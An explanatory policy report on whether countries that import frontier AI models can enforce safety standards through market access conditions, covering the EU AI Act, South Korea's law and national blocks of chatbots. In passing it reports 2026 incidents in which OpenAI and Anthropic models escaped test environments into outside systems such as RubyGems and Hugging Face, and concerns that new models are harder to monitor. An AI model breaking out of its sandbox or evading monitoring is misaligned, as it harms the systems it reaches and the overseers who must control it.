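# Can importing jurisdictions enforce frontier AI safety standards through market access conditions?

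## What does it mean to set import conditions on a frontier AI model?

A market access condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to offer something lawfully in a country, enforced by fines, restrictions or a ban. Governments have long set such conditions on cars, medicines and aircraft, wherever they are made, but applying them to frontier AI models is newer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that can write, program, analyse documents and do many other jobs, at or near the highest capability available at the time. Nearly every country uses these models, but very few have a company that builds one. Countries without such a company have few ways to influence how safe the models are. The most direct is to set conditions on their sale, though it is far from obvious that this works.

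### Who builds the models and who imports them

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and at least four. The two countries look closer by number of models. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the world's notable models that year.

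To build their own frontier models, other countries would need capital, energy, chips and talent on the American scale, and the policy writer Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks it is already too late for them to catch up. American companies' current computing power depends on decisions they made years ago, and the most ambitious projects elsewhere promise to reach the capacity that the United States had a year before. Leicht also doubts that a new training method will close the gap, since finding one takes a lot of computing power. Leicht is arguing that these countries should buy AI rather than build it, but the data-centre figures support the argument: Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. More governments now pursue "sovereign" AI strategies, but advanced model development remains concentrated in a small number of countries,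 according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

*Global AI Governance—Part 1* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) extends the distinction between AI developers and deployers from companies to countries. A company that trains a general-purpose model is a developer, and one that puts it to a particular use is a deployer. A developer state is home to companies that build the most powerful models, while a deployer state is home only to companies that use or adapt them. The paper counts "two to four genuine" developer states, with a grey zone of countries whose firms modify models so heavily that they might count as developers.

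Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a more precise test in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They ask whether any developer headquartered in the country had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model that reaches the threshold in a Californian law, which is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. France and Canada fall short, although Mistral and Cohere train and release general-purpose models there. Britain is harder to classify because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues write that the models a country without a frontier developer must govern are built "by companies it cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem, because such a country can license or refuse the sale of a model, even though it cannot license the training.

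### How a model enters a country

Customs officers can hold an imported car at the port until its papers are in order, but an AI model usually stays on a server abroad while only text crosses the border. Lawmakers therefore attach duties to the first supply of a model to customers in their territory, which EU law calls "placing on the market". The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, counts the first offer of a model through a website, a mobile app, a programming interface, a cloud service, a public download or a physical copy. It also counts a company's internal use of a model where that use is essential to a service for others. The duties apply wherever the company is based. These rules determine who owes the duty, but whom a government can act against if nobody performs it depends on how the model is supplied.

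With a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the developer usually runs the whole service, so a regulator can order it to refuse certain requests, switch off a feature for local users or close local accounts. If the developer ignores the order, the regulator can turn to internet providers to block the site and app stores to drop the app. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026, after users used it to produce sexualised images of women and children. A popular app can also fall under rules that legislators wrote with other services in mind. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

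When a developer offers a model through a programming interface, or API, a local firm can send requests to the developer's servers and build a product on the replies. The developer is abroad, but the local firm has an office, a bank account and often a licence it wants to keep, so a regulator can put pressure on it. A financial regulator, for example, could tell banks to use only models whose developers hand over certain test results, and the banks would then have to ask for them. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, expect deployers to welcome rules on developers, because deployers want safer products and somebody to share the liability with. But a mid-sized bank may not be able to get much from a supplier that hardly needs its business.

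Large cloud companies resell models from several developers, so a hospital can use a foreign model under a contract with its usual computing supplier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to a repository remains its provider even though another company hosts the files, and the same seems to apply to a model in a cloud catalogue. A regulator can still act through the cloud company. If the company has a subsidiary or data centres in the country, the regulator can tell it to remove a model from the catalogue that local customers see. Some governments are considering going further and requiring part of the supply chain to be located in their own country. Hacker and colleagues point to a draft EU certification scheme for cloud services whose highest level required local data storage and a global headquarters in the EU, though later drafts softened this.

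A model can also be imported inside another product, such as a medical device or office software. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter on AI and trade law, notes that AI in machinery and devices has reached foreign markets by passing each sector's own approvals, apparently without much trouble. Governments have the most control here, since an authority can refuse approval before anyone uses the product. But the approval covers how the product does one job. A model's capabilities come from its training and carry over to every system built on it, and Schwab and colleagues stress that no single application reveals them.

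The developer may also be separated from the importing market by several contracts. Suppose an American developer sells a model in Japan and a Japanese firm builds it into software for Europe. The European Commission treats the American developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the Japanese firm takes on the provider's duties.

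Regulators have the least control over models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be downloaded. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines. The website that hosts the files can remove them, but existing copies keep working because they don't depend on an account or service that could be shut off. The regulator can then act only against whoever runs a copy in the country. Even a firm that modifies the model takes over the provider's duties, by the Commission's rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In October 2026, the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

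Leicht writes that open models, API calls and consumer subscriptions are the dominant channels by volume of text processed. Product approval, the tool governments have the most practice using, probably applies to little of that traffic.

### What a condition can require

The strictest import condition is prior approval, under which nobody may supply the product until an authority has examined and approved it. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft work this way. A lighter condition is documentation, which requires the developer to keep a file on how it built and tested the model and hand it over on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the file required in the EU covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, its tests, and the computing power and energy it took. The developer must give a separate file to firms that build on the model.

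A law can also require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, a person or firm in the territory who answers for it. Hacker and colleagues observe that small states can usually write rules for foreign developers but then cannot reach the people responsible or their assets. A representative gives the regulator someone to contact, though that person or firm may not have the money to pay a penalty.

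A testing requirement can mean that an authority tests the model, or that the developer must test it and report the results. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to run evaluations themselves, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU. Other duties can begin or continue once the model is on sale, such as reporting serious incidents, watching for new risks and fixing weaknesses.

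Governments can also set conditions as customers. This requires no power over foreign companies, because a developer that wants the contract accepts its terms. To secure supply and fair prices, Leicht urges governments to negotiate framework agreements with the big developers that would also set terms for private buyers. A government could add a safety test to the same contract, though it could then ask for less on other terms.

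A government can back all of these with its power to take a service off the market, and it can use that power to bargain. Malaysia's regulator suspended Grok on 11 January 2026 and lifted the restriction later that month, after X, the social network that carries the chatbot, confirmed extra safeguards (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Indonesia let Grok back "conditionally" after X committed in writing to concrete steps against misuse. *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the Indonesian ministry said it would keep checking and could suspend the service again.

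### What the importer wants to control, and what it can get

"Safety" can refer to three things that an importer may want. One is an output property, which is visible in what the service does, such as whether Grok refuses to undress the person in a photograph. Anyone with an account can test this, and the developer can set it differently for each country.

A model property is a feature of the trained model itself, regardless of what the service around it permits. One example is the ability to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A filter may keep ordinary users from using that ability, but it remains in the weights, so anyone who steals the weights or gets past the filter can use it.

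A developer practice is something the company does, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical infrastructure behind them. That infrastructure may be in a data centre on another continent, and users in the EU would not notice whether the weights were well protected.

One harm can raise more than one of these concerns. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate them, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. An importing country can ask for a filter on the local service or for a model that cannot generate the images. So far, prohibitions in importing countries have addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

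"Enforce" also needs a careful definition, because a developer that faces a condition can comply in that market, comply everywhere or leave, and a government might call any of these a success. xAI seems to have combined the first two. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the company said it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Associated Press understood the editing ban, too, as limited to those places. An announcement also doesn't establish compliance. The company had said that it was restricting image tools to paying subscribers, but *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that free users could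 still open the editing tool the next morning.

A developer cannot always apply a rule only to the people it covers. When a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the think tank Brookings.

The value of each result depends on the importer's aim. If the aim is a particular property of the model's outputs, compliance in the importer's own market is enough. If the aim is to remove a biological-weapons capability, a safer version for one country protects it very little while neighbouring countries still have the original, because a pathogen can spread across borders. If the developer leaves the market instead, the capability still exists elsewhere. Protecting model weights from theft benefits every country, so one importer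 with enough leverage could in principle obtain that protection for the whole world, provided that it can verify that the developer has done the work.

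## What powers does the European Union have over foreign AI models, and how has it used them?

The EU has gone further than any other importing jurisdiction in making safety a condition of selling a frontier model. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties and to ask for a model's withdrawal. Few importers have as large a market or as detailed a law, so if market access conditions can work anywhere, they should work in the EU. In the first four months, however, the Commission formally used only its mildest power, requesting information.

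### Which companies the Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act applies to companies that place AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so OpenAI is subject to the same rules as France's Mistral. All providers of general-purpose AI models have a basic set of duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk have additional ones.

A model with systemic risk is, roughly, one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure capabilities, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. A model counts by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

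Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training is still going on. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission should usually hear of a new frontier model well before customers do. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission may reject the argument.

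### What the provider must do

Article 53 sets out the basic duties. The provider must keep one file for regulators and another for firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A company that releases an open-weight model under a free licence does not have to keep the two files unless the model poses systemic risk.

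A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical file, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the representative some independence, although the provider is still its client.

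The duties that matter most for safety are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must run their own evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models and their infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

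The EU has tried to control both the properties of models, through testing for dangerous capabilities, and the practices of developers, such as incident reporting and cybersecurity. This is more ambitious than telling a company what its chatbot may answer. The EU regulates outputs mostly through rules on AI systems, meaning the finished services that people use. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry labels. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. Indonesia and Malaysia suspended Grok over this kind of harm.

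Enforcement is divided the same way. Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also supervises systems built on the provider's own model, which should cover ChatGPT and Grok. National authorities supervise most other systems. Many member states were late, and by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This delay matters less for frontier models, because their providers deal directly with the AI Office.

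### No approval before release

Nothing in the Act requires a provider to get permission before it releases a general-purpose model, however capable the model is.

The AI Office can evaluate models, but a provider doesn't have to wait for an evaluation or its result before it starts selling. Lawyers also disagree about whether the office can evaluate a model that is not yet on the market. Press accounts are imprecise about these limits. Stan (2026), for example, wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release", which sounds like an approval stage.

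A provider must prepare before releasing a model, and by launch day it should have notified the Commission, appointed its representative, written its documentation and assessed the risks. A company that has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook described in the next part, also writes a report on the model's risks for the AI Office before launch, but it can launch without waiting for a reply.

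Companies that sign the Code judge for themselves whether the systemic risks are acceptable, and they base their "go/no-go decisions" on that judgement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code with companies' own safety policies.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market, although in many cases the provider carries it out alone. These rules don't cover the general-purpose models these systems are built on. The EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

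One reason to supervise models after release, recognised in one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), is that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. But the timing of supervision also determines who loses from delay. An aircraft manufacturer loses money while it waits for approval, so it has a strong reason to hand over its test results quickly. Under the AI Act, a model stays on sale however slowly the regulator works, and by the time the Commission has grounds to act, European firms may have built products on the model and will not want to lose it.

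### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify, among other things, how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice fills in the detail, and in August 2025 the Commission confirmed it as an official way to show compliance (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). It has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a company records facts about the model's training data, licences, energy and computing power (TechRepublic, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). The copyright chapter covers training data. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and asks them for a framework to find and reduce risks in advance.

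A company can sign all of the Code, part of it or none. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. An earlier list had 28 names, but none of the eight no longer listed builds frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest. Meta signed none of it and said the Code would take Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was on the list in 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not on it.

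A company can stay out of the Code without breaching the Act. Under Article 55(2), it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta would therefore have to show in its own way that it tests its models, reduces systemic risks, reports incidents and protects its weights. xAI must show alternative means only for transparency and copyright. The Act does not define "adequate", so a company outside the Code has more freedom than a signatory but less certainty about what the Commission will look for.

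Signing has other advantages. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies do face pressure to sign, but xAI and Meta resisted it, and no one has reported a penalty against either company for doing so.

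The main weakness is that signing proves little by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and in 2026 both had models break out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

Under Article 91 the Commission can formally ask a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A company can be fined solely for ignoring the request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

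Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, on two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information the Commission has already gathered is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and this doesn't depend on earlier requests. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can bring in outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its draft of the detailed procedure also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS.

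If the Commission finds a problem, it can turn to Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page gives the official wording, under which the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

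The first power does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The second covers systemic risk but depends on an evaluation, so the Commission seems to need one first if it wants a company to fix a dangerous model rather than withdraw it. The third power, which covers withdrawal, requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can therefore take a model off the market with fewer formal steps than it needs for a targeted repair. In practice it would need strong evidence for a withdrawal, since the provider has a right to be heard and can go to court.

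Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a company withdraw a model. A company that refuses can face a fine, so the request works much like an order, but Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no means of shutting off a service directly. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, cut off Grok themselves. A developer could refuse to comply, keep its service running in Europe and contest the fines. This is unlikely if it has large European customers, because they would be buying a service under a withdrawal request.

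Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the company can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the company's commitments binding and close the matter without imposing a measure. EU competition cases often end this way.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must hear the company's side first. Companies that use an AI practice banned by the Act face higher fines, of up to 7 percent of turnover.

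### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The basic duties and the safety duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to enforce them. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office spent the year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, described the approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission still calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", but it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

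The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The figures aren't quite comparable, since the second includes lawyers and policy staff as well as evaluators. Still, 36 people is a small team to examine models from several companies that each release a new one every few months. The scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate, add some expertise.

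On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked how companies protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The AI Office also pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler.

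Safety may have been the smaller part of this first round of requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described an "avalanche" of requests about copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Cornelißen notes that most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most serious incidents, received one in August.

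The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after reports of further incidents with OpenAI's agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for these providers "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission did not yet have the power to impose fines.

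In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

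Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If those requests were the only formal step, ENISA's tests took place outside the Commission's power to evaluate models. As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under the rules on general-purpose models and no restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model.

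### Are information requests enforcement?

The Commission considers its powers sufficient. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of frontier AI, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, which would mean that the law already requires what the companies are now calling for.

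The Commission began with information requests partly because the Act allows it to evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered proves insufficient. Four months is also a short time to build a case that will survive in court. The requests have some force of their own, because a company can be fined for misleading the Commission in its reply.

Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, calls requests a necessary first step but writes that they "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees with the Commission that the legal powers exist but says the AI Office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. He also complains that the EU learned of OpenAI's breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

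A stronger criticism, which more staff wouldn't fully answer, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Three civil society groups, with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and they asked it to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. Information requests don't solve the problem, because the answers come from the same companies. An evaluation could, at least for properties of the model, and the Commission didn't have to wait for the replies to begin one, because Article 92 lets it investigate a systemic risk directly.

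Developer practices are harder to change with these tools. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can simply report that it has fixed the problem, or shut down the model and use another. A recall would take one model away from European customers without changing the company's testing methods. Pandit would rather regulators check whether signatories keep their promises under the Code and specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved a safety problem. Under Article 93, the Commission could request such a safeguard after an evaluation. It could also make one binding without an evaluation, but only if the company offered it.

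## What can smaller importing countries require?

Countries with smaller markets than the EU's have mostly issued guidance for companies that build models and kept their binding rules for domestic firms. Several have still forced a foreign company to change its chatbot or withdraw it, usually under general privacy or internet laws.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The widest comparison is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a complete search found no such rules, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside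 experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

The mapping includes 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, but only 22 percent of these are in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the total, and Brazil's concern courts, elections and crime. The mapping covers the wording of rules and doesn't test whether companies follow them.

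Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws that bind the companies that build general-purpose models. The mapping is inconsistent about whether Korean law requires model evaluation. According to its summary, there is no binding duty outside the EU to evaluate a model, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean law as one. Either way, Korea's duty to assess and manage risks is binding.

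Schwab and colleagues find that eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act against a company because of what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a company change one. The paper does not count the countries that could keep a model off their market, and its figure for evaluators with enforcement powers probably understates the power to exclude, because the mapping leaves out most general laws that happen to cover AI. Indonesia and Malaysia, which are not in the sample, had no AI statute when they suspended Grok.

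### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026), its strictest duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a grave risk to people's fundamental rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such a system and keep monitoring it.

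The EU's threshold is one-tenth of Korea's, and crossing it is enough by default for a model to be classed as a systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally fall within the EU category but outside the Korean one. The Korean duties cover model properties and developer practices, but Schwab and colleagues note that the Act does not name any catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

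A foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue above one trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue above 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users in Korea, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The American International Trade Administration adds that a company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. This matters less for frontier models, because the companies that build them are mostly very large. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named both companies as likely to be covered.

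The fines are a bigger weakness. The maximum is 30 million won, about $21,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A frontier developer probably wouldn't change its plans to avoid a fine of 30 million won. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that skips its risk assessment can therefore be fined only if it disobeys an order from the ministry to do one.

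According to Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. South Korea can therefore exclude a model, at least in law, but it has few options between a trivial fine and this very disruptive order.

The government has not yet used either power against a frontier developer under this Act. It deferred fines for at least a year, and the grace period ends in January 2027. The newspaper ETNews reported in December 2026 that the Korean employers' federation had asked for an extension because the detailed criteria were still unsettled. A draft notice would add incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

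Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August alone (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and supervise models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, even if the company had not met all three conditions. In November the presidential AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

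### Countries without a binding law on developers

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government but contains no penalties, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose models. Companies may still face pressure to comply. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms read a ministry's guidance as meaning "obey", and that the pressure comes through sourcing and bidding for contracts. Such guidance works best on companies that depend on the ministry's goodwill. Canada's code is also voluntary, and a Canadian expert thought it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

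The mapping lists twelve binding British provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. 진 (2026) reported in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* that the British government ruled out its own AI regulation law in December 2026. The headline quotes a fear that such a law would only block the country's access to the most advanced models.

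Brazil's 2023 general AI bill would require developers to assess systemic risks, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. It was still before the legislature on 30 July 2026, and similarly demanding bills drafted in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile had not passed by then either. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, since the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

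India puts its binding duties on online platforms. Under rules from February 2026, a platform that fails to act on certain unlawful material loses its legal protection from liability for what users post. The rules can keep harmful outputs from spreading, but they require nothing from the company that trained the model.

Australia may soon join the EU and South Korea in regulating developer practices. ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that Australia was preparing a law to require risk assessments and incident reports, but as of early December it was only a plan.

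### When one country shuts a service out

Italy used privacy law to become the first Western country to force a major chatbot offline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority temporarily stop a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day.

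The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met a list of demands. The company published more information about its data processing, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and gave people in Europe a form to object to the use of their data for training. Italy obtained these changes in about four weeks, far faster than the EU has moved under the AI Act. But the Garante was enforcing privacy rules and had not asked OpenAI to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

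Many users seem to have got round Italy's block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. Even if determined users evade it, a block like this puts commercial pressure on a company, which loses new customers and business contracts, but it is a poor way to keep a dangerous capability from someone who is looking for it.

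The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data the chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so people in Italy could still run a copy or use one hosted by another company.

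South Korea got more concessions from the same company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the advice of the Korean privacy regulator. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after the company revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. A company's interest in the market may therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty, although two cases are too few to show it.

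China has the strictest entry condition in force. Unlike a small importer, it builds strong models, but its system shows what approval before release can look like. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. Officials test chatbots before launch and can delay them, so the filing works much like a licence.

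The accompanying technical standard sets pass marks, which almost no other country has done. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights.

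The Chinese system therefore controls outputs. It does little about a model's hidden capabilities or how a developer guards its weights. A company may also use an unregistered model internally if it doesn't offer the service to the public. No American frontier developer has registered a chatbot. China can accept the absence of American chatbots because its users have capable domestic ones, but the same rule could leave users in most importing countries without any frontier model.

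### Regulating the local firms that use foreign models

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that small states can regulate deployers even where they cannot reach developers. Training a frontier model takes extraordinary resources, but adapting one for a hospital or a bank is much like ordinary software development, so they expect many firms to do it. A government can penalise a local firm without help from abroad. Firms that follow the rules want the regulator to catch rivals that don't, and no small group of very large firms shares an interest in lax enforcement. Regulators may also find it easier to hire people who understand applications than to compete with frontier developers for staff. The argument depends on competition among deployers, and Hacker and colleagues advise governments to prevent concentration in that market first.

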